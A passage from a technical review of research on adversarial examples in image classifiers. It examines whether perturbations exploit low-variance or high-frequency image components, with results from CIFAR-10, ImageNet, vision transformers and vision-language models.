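On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images, and concluded that the detection method works only on MNIST. Their explanation of the MNIST result is convincing, but their CIFAR-10 experiment does not refute Hendrycks and Gimpel's, because it measured a different quantity and used different perturbations. Carlini and Wagner compared average coefficients without whitening them, and they used an attack that searches for the smallest possible perturbation. Elsewhere in their paper, this attack needed perturbations with an average length of only 0.17 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The perturbations that Hendrycks and Gimpel made for CIFAR-10 in a similar experiment had a length of 0.43.

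### How whitening exaggerates small changes

Whitening makes almost any perturbation look concentrated in the last components. If a perturbation moves an image by δᵢ along component i, the whitened coefficient changes by δᵢ/σᵢ, which is large wherever the standard deviation σᵢ is tiny.

Whitening can make even random noise look concentrated in the low-variance components. Suppose noise with a total length of 0.5 spreads evenly over the 3,072 components of a CIFAR-10 image, changing each by about 0.009. That change is about a thousandth of a standard deviation along a component with a standard deviation of 10, but nine standard deviations along one with a standard deviation of 0.001. After whitening, the noise therefore appears ten thousand times larger in the second component. Hendrycks and Gimpel compared adversarial images only with clean ones, so their results cannot show whether adversarial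 perturbations are really concentrated in the last components or only appear to be because of whitening.

*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) uses the same arithmetic. If the perturbation is independent of the image, its variance adds to that of the data, and the relative increase is greatest where the data vary least. On CIFAR-10, the variance of adversarial images along the last component came much closer to its theoretical maximum than the variance of images with random noise did. This suggests that adversarial perturbations favour that component to some degree.

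Even a real excess in the last components may contribute little to an attack's success. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) applied principal component analysis to a hidden layer of a network trained on ImageNet, rather than to the pixels. Some adversarial images were five or ten standard deviations from the mean along the last components. A detector based on these components was more than 99% accurate, but Li and Li abandoned it because the components hardly affected the network's classification. An attacker who knew about the detector could therefore remove the excess and still fool the network.

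### Where the shortest perturbations lie

In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) measured perturbations without whitening them. The thesis examined whether a network's margins predict its accuracy on new images, using convolutional networks from a public competition on that question. Mouton chose the most accurate, the median and the least accurate network from each of four collections, two trained on CIFAR-10 (one with augmented images), one on SVHN and one on CINIC-10, another set of small photographs. For 10,000 images per network, Mouton searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary and split the path to it into principal components.

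| Components | Share of the images' variance | Share of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 70% | about 1% or less |
| Middle | 29% | the rest, roughly 20–60% |
| Lowest | 1% | generally 40–80% |

The perturbations lie almost entirely outside the directions in which images vary most, as the first prediction requires. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top group contains only a few of the components, and noise spread evenly over all of them would also lie almost entirely outside that group.

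Comparing the middle and lowest groups is more informative. Evenly spread noise would give every component the same share, but in Mouton's networks the middle components had the largest individual shares. The lowest components each had a small share, but their total was large because there are so many of them.

Mouton got that total by summing the absolute values of the coefficients, which gives large groups of small coefficients more weight than summing the squares would. For example, if each of 500 middle components had a coefficient of 2 and each of 2,500 lowest components had a coefficient of 1, the lowest group would have 71% of the sum of absolute values but 56% of the squared length. Since an ℓ2 limit applies to the squared length, the lowest components probably matter somewhat less than the table suggests.

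A peak in the middle fits a regularised form of inverse-variance weighting, but not the simplest form, in which weights keep growing as the variance falls. In least-squares fitting, a penalty on large weights adds a constant τ to every variance, as training against attacks does in Kumano's formula. When the variance falls as f⁻² and the class difference as f⁻¹·⁵, the weights rise with frequency until the variance drops to 3τ, then fall. A class difference that fades faster in the lowest-variance components would also produce a peak, as would stopping training before the weights there had settled, as in the analysis by Haldar and colleagues. Mouton's measurements are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

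The lowest components could also contribute to adversarial vulnerability through weights left over from initialization. If the training images do not vary at all along a direction, gradient descent never changes a fully connected first layer's weights along it, so those weights keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. An attacker can exploit these weights, although they reflect neither a class difference nor overfitting.

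Mouton also compared margins with accuracy, measuring the distance to the decision boundary within sets of ten components at a time. In the first CIFAR-10 collection, networks with wider margins along the highest-variance components tended to be more accurate. Along later components, more accurate networks tended to have narrower margins. This would be expected if relying on low-variance components both raises accuracy and reduces robustness. However, the evidence is only correlational, and in a second collection margins along the later components predicted accuracy about as well as margins along randomly chosen components.

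### Removing the low-variance components

If low-variance components make a network vulnerable, a network that never receives them should be harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST by training 26 fully connected networks, each on a different number of the highest-variance components, from 9 to all 784. The most robust network used 25 components, and the perturbations needed to fool it were nearly three times as long as those needed to fool the network that used all 784. The networks with more than 25 components were all at least 97% accurate, so most of the removed components contributed little to accuracy.

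Carlini and Wagner projected the images onto the highest-variance components, converted them back into pixels, and trained a convolutional network on the result. It was no more robust than a convolutional network trained on the original images, which was already harder to fool than the best of the fully connected networks. The projection may not have helped because small shared filters already make it difficult for a convolutional network to put a large weight on one particular component, as Tanay and colleagues found when they tried to edit such networks. But an attacker could still fool the network through the high-variance components alone, so on MNIST low variance cannot be the main reason why convolutional networks are vulnerable.

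## How much the fine detail of an image says about its class

The second prediction is that low-variance directions predict the class. Researchers have mostly tested it by separating the fine detail of images, where photographs vary least, from their broad shapes.

### Training on fine detail alone

Networks can predict an image's class from its fine detail much better than chance. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained and tested networks on filtered photographs from ImageNet, where guessing among the 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy. With a severe high-pass filter, which leaves only fine detail, accuracy exceeded 50%, although people could see almost nothing in the images until the researchers rescaled them. With a severe low-pass filter, which reduces the images to blobs of colour, accuracy exceeded 30%.

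The width of these filters is the side of the square of Fourier waves that they keep. A low-pass filter centres the square on frequency zero and a high-pass filter centres it on the highest frequency. Yin and colleagues also trained networks with milder filters, and reported these widths and accuracies:

| Dataset | Filter and width | Share of waves kept | Accuracy | Accuracy without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
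| ImageNet | Low-pass, 45 | 4% | 70.8% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet | High-pass, 223 | 99% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-pass, 15 | 22% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | High-pass, 31 | 94% | 93.8% | 96.3% |

The two high-pass filters in the table remove only the average brightness and the exactly horizontal or vertical stripes, so their results tell us little about fine detail. The low-pass results are more informative. On ImageNet, a network that never received 96% of the waves lost only about five percentage points of accuracy.

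High accuracy on fine detail alone does not show how much an ordinary network relies on it, because a network trained on high-pass images has nothing else to learn from. In the worked example, L and H were independent, so the optimal weight on H was the same whether or not L was available. If H were instead a faint, noisy copy of L, equal to a hundredth of the value along L plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, H alone would give 76% accuracy. But it would add nothing once the classifier had L, so its optimal weight would be zero. The small loss of accuracy from low-pass filtering suggests that fine and coarse detail carry much of the same information about the class in photographs too.

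Fine detail includes edges as well as texture. The outline of an object contains high-frequency waves, so a high-pass photograph still shows where the edges are. A nonlinear network can recognise a shape from those edges even if their exact positions vary between photographs. That variation would blur the edges out of a class's mean image. The accuracy above 50% therefore does not measure how slowly the difference between class means fades with frequency, which determines the weights in the linear model.

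### Predictions that follow the fine detail

*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) examined networks trained on ordinary images. They split each colour channel into Fourier components, put those within a radius r of frequency zero into a low-frequency part and the rest into a high-frequency part, and converted both parts back into pixels.

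With r set to 12, Wang and colleagues found eight CIFAR-10 test images that ResNet-18, a convolutional network, classified correctly from the high-frequency part alone but wrongly from the low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original and the high-frequency part is barely visible. An ordinary network can therefore base a decision on detail that people hardly notice. But the eight images were selected as illustrations, so they do not show how often this happens.

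Removing the fine detail is also a much larger change than an adversarial perturbation. If power falls as 1/f² and the pixels of a typical CIFAR-10 image have a standard deviation of 0.2, the part of the image beyond radius 12 has a length of nearly 4. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded with perturbations whose average length was 0.17. A network could withstand small changes to an image's fine detail and still fail when all of it is removed.

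Wang and colleagues also filtered the inputs of an object detector trained on ordinary photographs. Its mean average precision, a standard score for finding and naming objects, was 35.6% on the originals, 27.5% on the low-frequency parts and 10.7% on the high-frequency parts. Most of the detector's performance therefore came from coarse structure. Some of each drop may be due to the unfamiliar look of filtered images rather than the missing information.

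Wang and colleagues made a trained CIFAR-10 network less sensitive to fine detail by smoothing the filters in its first layer, mixing each weight with its neighbours. At the strongest setting, accuracy under a multi-step attack that could change each pixel by 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. They did not retrain the network after smoothing, which may explain part of this drop. The attack still succeeded on most images, although smoothing should have helped much more if fine detail were the main source of adversarial vulnerability.

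### Coarse detail comes first

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and repeatedly tested it on low-frequency versions of the training images to see whether it learned the low or high frequencies first. After one pass through the data, it classified about 40% of the r = 4 versions correctly. They trained another network on randomly shuffled labels. It needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy, and almost nothing it learned helped it classify the r = 4 versions.

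Wang and colleagues attribute this order to the data. In their view, coarse patterns predict the labels of more images, so learning them lowers the loss fastest. They tested the idea by training networks on one part of the images and measuring accuracy on the original test images:

| Radius r | Trained on the low-frequency part | Trained on the high-frequency part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
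| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing gives 10%, so fine detail looks nearly useless here, which seems to conflict with the ImageNet result. The results probably differ because Yin and colleagues filtered their test images in the same way as their training images, whereas Wang and colleagues tested on the original images, whose coarse part is much stronger than anything in the training images. The low scores may be due more to that mismatch than to a lack of information in the fine detail.

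Variance may also partly explain why the network learns coarse detail first. Coarse detail has the most variance, and in a linear model, gradient descent settles the weights along high-variance directions first. Variance alone cannot explain this tendency, because shuffling the labels removed it without changing the images. The classes also have to differ along the high-variance directions.

Researchers use "frequency" in two senses. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes image frequency, which describes how fine the detail in an image is, from response frequency, which measures how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes. Networks often learn low frequencies first in both senses, but the two are separate. For example, a linear classifier with a large weight on one very fine wave responds to high image frequencies, although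 its score is a simple, linear function of the input.

Networks may overcome the small scale of fine detail through batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Wang and colleagues found that a network with batch normalisation picked up more of both the low- and high-frequency parts of images, and suggested that the rescaling makes weak but predictive signals easier to learn. Consistent with this, batch normalisation helped less when they trained on low-frequency images alone, especially at small cutoff radii. The rescaling would roughly correspond to inverse-variance weighting, though they did not measure the weight the network gave each frequency.

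### Learning from perturbations

The filtering experiments concern the information in images, not in adversarial perturbations. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues tested perturbations directly, in two versions. In one, they picked a target class for each training image at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that all images of one class had the same wrong target. The target served as the label of the perturbed image. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's images into a few broad classes. The new networks reached these accuracies on ordinary test images with correct labels:

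| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, an image's visible content does not predict its label, so the network has to learn mostly from the perturbations. A perturbation may also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class, and Goh found that a network could get a small part of its accuracy this way. The fixed rule guards against this because visible content then consistently predicts the wrong class, and a network that learned from it would do badly on the test. The 43.7% accuracy under the fixed rule is therefore more convincing than the result with random targets, although it is lower.

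Yin and colleagues thought the class information in the perturbations was probably connected to the fine detail of images. In the philosophical essay *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) suggested that people may miss the useful features because these are "high-frequency features" spread across the image. Neither suggestion follows from the accuracies above. A more direct test would split the perturbations into coarse and fine parts and train a new network on each.

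### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran built perturbations that carry no information about the class by using the network under attack and ten others, all ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Each step of the attack pushed the image towards the target class for the first network while keeping the other ten networks' predictions correct. This removed any pattern the networks share from the perturbation.

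With perturbations of length up to 2.5, the attack fooled the original network 99.3% of the time but a newly trained one only 1.7% of the time. An ordinary attack of the same size transferred to a new network 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation. A network trained on the ordinary perturbations scored 33.2% on correctly labelled test images, while one trained on perturbations from the new attack scored 2.8%. The second network had instead learned to give each image the wrong label that the rule assigned to its visible content, and did so for 70.8% of the images.

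Ilyas and colleagues saw the result as support for their account of transfer. In their own tests, the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also the ones that the original perturbations fooled most often. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they do not transfer and networks learn nothing useful from them.

They also argued that networks trained on their fixed-target images learn more from the perturbations than from the visible content. Nakkiran's replication supports this only for perturbations limited in length. With that limit, the network gave the correct class for 33.2% of test images and the rule's wrong label for 27.3%. When the limit was on the change to each pixel, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

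Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no fragile clue. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two classes even if every pixel moves by 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted nearly all the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel reversed almost all its decisions. After one pass through the data, the network was still robust. As in Tanay and Griffin's experiments with noisy images, the weakness came from overfitting.

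These results limit what the Gaussian model can explain. If the data's covariance determined every weak direction, networks with the same design and training data would share them all, and Nakkiran's perturbations would transfer. But Nakkiran designed the attack to avoid shared weaknesses, so its success does not show how much those weaknesses contribute to ordinary perturbations. The high transfer rate of the ordinary attack suggests that they contribute a lot.

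### Fine detail in current vision models

Work from 2026 has measured how much fine detail survives in large vision models trained on ordinary images. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) kept such models fixed and trained only a linear classifier on their outputs, using 16 labelled images per class. Both the training and test images contained only frequencies of 32 cycles per image or more. Averaged over 11 datasets, the accuracies were:

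| Model | Accuracy on fine detail alone | Share of its accuracy on unfiltered images |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1% | 65% |
| DINOv2 | 49.5% | 60% |
| SigLIP | 44.7% | 54% |
| CLIP | 36.7% | 49% |

The DINO models learned from images alone, while SigLIP and CLIP learned to match images with text. The results from these models are better evidence about ordinary training than those of Yin and colleagues, because the models were not trained on filtered images and so their training did not specifically reward preserving fine detail. The results still do not show that a classifier would use the fine detail if the coarse detail were also available.

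The usefulness of fine detail also depends on the task. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) applied low-pass and high-pass filters of seven sizes each and concluded that high frequencies matter far more for telling similar categories apart than for general classification. Accuracy on the finer distinctions collapsed under strong low-pass filtering but not under high-pass filtering.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, removed fine detail only at test time, which comes closer to measuring what an ordinary model relies on. They compared models with people who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 classes. Error consistency measures how much two observers' mistakes fall on the same images, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For a large version of OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart of CLIP,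 blurring the images raised error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37. Blurring also made the model more likely to classify by shape when an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

The model's decisions must therefore depend partly on detail that people do not use at such short viewing times. However, a model can reach the highest error consistency only if it is about as accurate as people, so blurring may raise error consistency partly by bringing the model's accuracy closer to theirs. The blur also removes far more than a small perturbation would change. The experiment therefore supports the claim that current models use fine detail, but it does not show that this use makes them easy to fool.

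## Which spatial frequencies trained networks are sensitive to

Filtering cannot show which frequencies make a network easy to fool, so researchers have also added patterns of known frequency to intact images and checked whether the network's answer changed. In its simplest form, the first prediction implies that standard training should leave networks most sensitive to the finest patterns, because photographs vary least at those frequencies.

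### The Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map plots a classifier's error under noise of a fixed size at each spatial frequency in turn. Yin and colleagues produced theirs in five steps:

1. They took one wave from the Fourier basis and scaled it to length 1.
2. They multiplied it by a norm v, the same for every wave, and made it positive or negative at random.
3. They added it to a test image, treating each colour channel independently.
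4. They did this for many images and recorded how often the network was wrong.
5. They coloured one point of the map according to that error rate, with the lowest frequencies at the centre, and moved on to the next wave.

On CIFAR-10, with v = 4 and 1,000 test images, a convolutional network with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern with v = 15.7, and some waves cut its accuracy below 30%. However, the ImageNet map covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies, up to 31 cycles per image. An image 224 pixels wide can hold waves of up to 112 cycles, so the map leaves out about 92% of the waves, including all the finest ones.

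For a linear classifier, a heat map would show the size of the weight on each wave, since noise of length v in one wave shifts the score by v times that weight. The networks tolerate noise best at the frequencies where images vary most, which fits inverse-variance weighting. At other frequencies the maps are less informative, because once the noise is strong enough to reduce a network to guessing, a larger weight doesn't visibly raise the error rate.

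The noise, with a norm of 4, is also more than twenty times as long as the average perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on CIFAR-10. The linear model accounts for much of this gap. Suppose a classifier puts equal weight on all 3,072 waves of a CIFAR-10 image, 1,024 in each colour channel. Adding noise of length 4 to one wave in each channel then typically moves the image only about 0.12 towards or away from the boundary, because most of the movement is parallel to the boundary. An adversarial perturbation combines all the waves with the right signs, so its full length moves the image towards the boundary.

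### Perturbations spread across the spectrum

Yin and colleagues also measured the frequencies in adversarial perturbations. They attacked every test image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that each raise the network's loss. They subtracted the original image from each attacked image, applied the Fourier transform to the difference, and averaged the amplitudes over the successful attacks. For the network with standard training, the perturbations were spread almost evenly across all frequencies.

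Such perturbations are high-frequency only in comparison with photographs. The average coarse wave contributes as much to them as the average fine one, but most of the waves that fit into an image are fine, so most of the perturbation is fine detail. In a 32×32-pixel image, about 80% of the squared length of an evenly spread perturbation would lie above 8 cycles per image, compared with about 24% for a photograph whose power falls as 1/f².

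In the linear model, the shortest perturbation is proportional to the weights, so if its spectrum is flat, the weights are equal at all frequencies. When variance falls as f⁻², equal weights require the class difference to fall as f⁻², which is the case b = 2 in the earlier derivation. Every octave then contributes equally to the classifier's accuracy, because higher octaves contain more waves, which offsets the weaker signal in each.

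Perturbations contain far more fine detail, relative to coarse detail, than photographs do, so the first prediction holds in that sense. As with Mouton's principal components, this is a weak test, because evenly spread noise would also pass it, and a network whose weights had nothing to do with image statistics could produce the same result. Yin and colleagues add that a perturbation's spectrum depends on how the adversary constructs it. For example, many attacks use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which adds fine detail that the gradient does not contain.

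### Why removing fine detail does not make a network robust

Several researchers have proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it discards much of an image's fine detail. Compressing each image before classifying it would remove perturbations that consisted only of such detail. Yin and colleagues use the heat map to explain why this defence fails. A network with standard training is sensitive to noise at nearly every frequency, so an attacker who knows about the compression can look for lower-frequency perturbations that survive it and cause errors.

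In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images without fine detail, keeping only the lowest-frequency quarter of each image's Fourier components. The network reached 92.0% accuracy on ordinary test images but only 0.05% under a 20-step attack. Similar networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 64-pixel images, scored zero under attack. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the perturbations were concentrated in the frequencies kept in the training images, although the attack could use any frequency.

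This result is weaker evidence against the low-variance explanation than it seems. The attack could change each pixel by 8/255, which on CIFAR-10 allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 1.7. That is ten times what Carlini and Wagner needed, so even a network whose boundary was several times further away might have failed. The linear model also predicts only a small benefit from discarding high frequencies. With b = 2, removing every frequency above 8 in a 32-pixel image makes the boundary about 1.6 times as far from the class means, because the remaining waves still differ greatly in variance and the classifier still relies on the lower-variance ones.

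*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) examines networks whose training is guided by neural data. It also finds, as its title indicates, that their gain in robustness is separable from the frequencies they rely on.

### Attacks at one frequency at a time

Another weakness of filtering is that removing low frequencies also removes much of what identifies the object, so the result cannot be fairly compared with that of removing high ones. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. They let an attacker search for the most damaging perturbation restricted to one frequency at a time, whereas a heat map shows the effect of a fixed wave.

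The attack used the 64 DCT waves of an 8 by 8 pixel block, the same ones JPEG uses. At each step, it computed the gradient of the loss, split it into DCT waves, set all but the chosen frequency to zero, and converted the result back into pixels. It then moved every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of this filtered gradient. The change to each pixel was limited to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for TinyImageNet and ImageNet. The network was most vulnerable at the frequency where accuracy fell furthest.

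ResNet-18s with standard training were most vulnerable to high-frequency attacks on CIFAR-10, as the simple version of the first prediction implies, but to low- to middle-frequency attacks on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. When Maiya and colleagues let the attack use any frequency, the network's gradients showed the same difference between datasets. The pattern also appeared in a VGG-16, an older convolutional design.

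The sign step added higher frequencies to these attacks. Keeping only the signs of a smooth striped wave turns it into a square wave, and about 19% of a square wave's squared length lies above the original frequency. Fine detail could therefore account for some of a low-frequency attack's success. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the datasets, because attacks with an ℓ2 limit, which do not need the sign step, gave similar gradient spectra.

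In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues removed frequencies during training. They divided the 64 frequencies into four bands, set a random share of one band to zero in the training images, and then tested the network on ordinary images. Removing 90% of the lowest band had very different costs:

| Dataset | Approximate loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 percentage points |
| TinyImageNet | 10 percentage points |
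| ImageNet | 35 percentage points |

Removing nearly all of the highest band made little or no difference, except on CIFAR-10. So networks trained on the larger datasets seem to need coarse detail more and the finest detail less.

Wang and colleagues trained fairly accurate networks on the coarse detail of CIFAR-10 images alone, so the small loss on that dataset does not mean that coarse detail contains little information. The loss was probably small because the network could learn the same classes from the other bands, and because random removal still left some of the lowest band available to it. The experiment also does not measure vulnerability: in the worked example, removing L would reduce accuracy as much as removing H, but only H makes the classifier easy to fool.

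### Conflicting results on ImageNet

In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) reached a different conclusion about ImageNet. They measured sensitivity without attacks or added noise, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Because the Fourier transform only rotates the axes, transforming this gradient gives the gradient with respect to each wave.

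To get a single curve for each network, Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged the gradient over the colour channels, transformed it into spatial frequencies, and squared the amplitudes. They then added up the power of all waves with the same frequency and divided by the total, leaving out frequency zero. Finally, they averaged the curves over 1,000 validation images. ImageNet networks with standard training were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the peak as lying at medium and high frequencies.

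They saw support for this in Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, which reported that low-frequency attacks were less effective than unrestricted ones against a network with standard training. But restricting an attack can only reduce the damage that the best perturbation does, whichever frequencies remain. A comparison between restricted attacks is more informative, and it supports the opposite conclusion.

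Sharma and colleagues split each perturbation into DCT waves across the whole 299-pixel image and kept only some of them. They attacked NASNet, an accurate ImageNet network with standard training, on 1,000 test images. Attacks limited to the lowest frequencies did better than attacks limited to middle frequencies, to high frequencies, or to a random selection of the same number of waves. This agrees with Maiya and colleagues that ImageNet networks are not most vulnerable to changes in the finest detail.

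However, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, and Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations of this size are visible. This makes the attacks' success less surprising. Maiya and colleagues used a limit of 4/255 on ImageNet and report that their low-frequency perturbations were imperceptible.

Much of the remaining conflict may come from how each study groups the frequencies. The table gives the frequencies in cycles per image.

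| Study | Measure | Low frequencies on ImageNet | Most sensitive frequencies on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Error under random noise | Map ends at 31 of 112 | All but the lowest on the map |
| Sharma and colleagues | Success of restricted attacks | Up to 64 of 149, in a typical setting | Low |
| Maiya and colleagues | Accuracy under single-frequency attacks | Up to at least 84 of 112 | Low to middle |
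| Krishnamachari and colleagues | Gradient power, summed over rings | Up to 37 of 112 | Middle, or middle and high |

The figure for Maiya and colleagues assumes that their attack works block by block, as JPEG does. An 8-pixel block is too small to hold a full cycle of a coarse wave, so many coarse shapes fall into its lowest few frequencies. Under this assumption, the lower half of the block's 64 frequencies includes stripes that repeat 84 times across a 224-pixel image. A wave with 60 cycles across the image is therefore low-frequency by this definition but medium-frequency in the scheme of Krishnamachari and colleagues.

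Adding up the power in each ring also moves the peak towards higher frequencies, because outer rings contain more waves. The ring at 60 cycles has about three times as many waves as the ring at 20, so if both rings have the same total power, a single wave at 20 cycles has about three times the power of one at 60. A network can therefore be most sensitive to individual low-frequency waves even when the ring totals peak at middle frequencies.

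Both ways of counting are valid, but they measure different things. The power of a single wave shows how well an attack restricted to that wave would work, while a ring's total shows how well an attack could work by combining all the waves at that frequency. On CIFAR-10, Krishnamachari and colleagues found that networks were most sensitive to high frequencies, whereas Yin and colleagues found a flat spectrum. The same distinction may reconcile these results, because the ring totals of a flat spectrum rise with frequency until only the corners of the spectrum are left.

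### Why the weak point depends on the dataset

Differences in method cannot explain why a single study finds networks vulnerable to different frequencies on different datasets, but image size might. The highest frequency in a CIFAR-10 image is 16 cycles per image, which counts as low in a 224-pixel image. If the most useful features always had between 10 and 30 cycles per image, they would be among the finest details on CIFAR-10 and among the coarser ones on ImageNet.

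Two findings suggest that image size is not the whole explanation. Maiya and colleagues shrank the images of TinyImageNet and ImageNet, trained new networks on them, and saw similar behaviour. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that networks trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs the same size as CIFAR-10 images, were most sensitive to low frequencies.

The evidence conflicts for CIFAR-100, which also has images of this size. Huang and colleagues split finished perturbations into low- and high-frequency parts and added each part to clean images. With filters of the same width, the high-frequency part did more damage than the low-frequency part on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Krishnamachari and colleagues found CIFAR-100 networks most sensitive to high frequencies. Huang and colleagues' method compares equal numbers of waves, so adding up the rings may again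 explain the disagreement.

The linear model allows for such differences between datasets, because the optimal weights depend on how quickly the class difference fades with frequency. The digits in SVHN differ mostly in their broad strokes, so a weak point at low frequencies is plausible. But this explanation came after the result, and testing it would require measuring how quickly the class differences fade in each dataset and predicting the weak point before attacking the network. Without such a measurement, the model could fit almost any result.

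Krishnamachari and colleagues came closer to testing inverse-variance weighting by training networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Severe noise in the training images shifted the networks' sensitivity towards lower frequencies. Inverse-variance weighting predicts this shift, because noise that is independent from pixel to pixel adds the same variance to every wave, as the constant τ does in Kumano's formula.

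Heavy blur also shifted sensitivity towards lower frequencies, which is harder to explain. If blurring reduces a fine wave to a tenth of its strength, the class difference along it falls to a tenth and the variance to a hundredth. The optimal weight therefore becomes ten times larger, which undoes the blur. A penalty on large weights could prevent this. Once the variance is far below the constant τ that the penalty adds to it, the weight depends almost entirely on the class difference and falls with it. Rounding pixel values adds a little noise and would have a similar effect. The blur result is evidence against pure inverse-variance weighting, but not against the regularised form, which Mouton's measurements on principal components also suggested.

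### Convolutional networks and transformers

Most of the early experiments used convolutional networks. Vision transformers instead divide an image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They generated adversarial images for each network, applied low-pass filters of increasing width to them, and compared the network's accuracy on the filtered adversarial images with its accuracy on filtered clean images.

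When a filter kept only the lowest frequencies, convolutional networks had almost the same accuracy on adversarial and clean images. As the filter let through higher frequencies, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to a peak, around 40% on CIFAR-10, and then fell to zero. For transformers on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean and adversarial images already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on convolutional networks work through the middle and high frequencies, while low and middle frequencies matter most for attacks on transformers.

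The comparison has a weakness, because the filter blurs the image as well as the perturbation. Huang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 with standard training classified only 17.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly when the images kept only their central 8 by 8 frequencies. An attack can lower that accuracy by at most 17.9 percentage points, so a small gap does not show that the coarse part of the perturbation is harmless. If transformers classify blurred images more accurately, the same perturbation could produce a larger gap for them.

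Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by swapping frequencies between clean and adversarial images, which keeps the images sharp. For a ResNet-18 with standard training, the middle and high frequencies of the adversarial images still caused most of the drop in accuracy. They report this check for ResNet-18 but not for transformers, so their conclusion is better supported for convolutional networks than for transformers.

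They also suggest that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively make convolutional networks less vulnerable. The peak of about 40% is not evidence that the defence works, because the attacks did not take the filter into account. The networks that Huang and colleagues trained on low frequencies failed almost completely when an attack targeted them directly.

Results for transformers on ImageNet are inconclusive. Krishnamachari and colleagues found a vision transformer sensitive to middle and high frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) examined the perturbations that a 20-step attack found against a transformer with standard training. These perturbations contained less fine detail than those against its CIFAR-10 counterpart, and their middle frequencies were more prominent than in those against either of two other ImageNet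 models. This supports the finding of Maiya and colleagues that vulnerability shifts to lower frequencies on ImageNet, though not to the lowest.

### Vision-language models

Models that combine images and text show no single weak band either. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that attacks on CLIP, like the gradients of its loss, tend towards middle and high frequencies. The proposed explanation is that perturbations at these frequencies do more damage for their size, so an attacker working within a size limit ends up using them without aiming to.

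*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used a method from the study of human vision to measure how sensitive two InternVL models were to patterns at each frequency, then added noise of equal strength in different frequency ranges. The noise reduced accuracy most at the frequencies where the models were most sensitive, as one would expect of a classifier that gives those frequencies a large weight. The noise did not depend on the images, so the experiment is closer to a heat map than to an attack, although the paper calls the noise adversarial.

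In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026), attacks succeeded in every band they tried. The target was Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model answering 400 multiple-choice questions about images. The attack could change each pixel by 8/255, and after each step it kept only the part of the perturbation in the chosen band:

| Frequencies available to the attack | Success rate |
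|---|---|
| All | 81.25% |
| Low only | 79.0% |
| High only | 82.25% |

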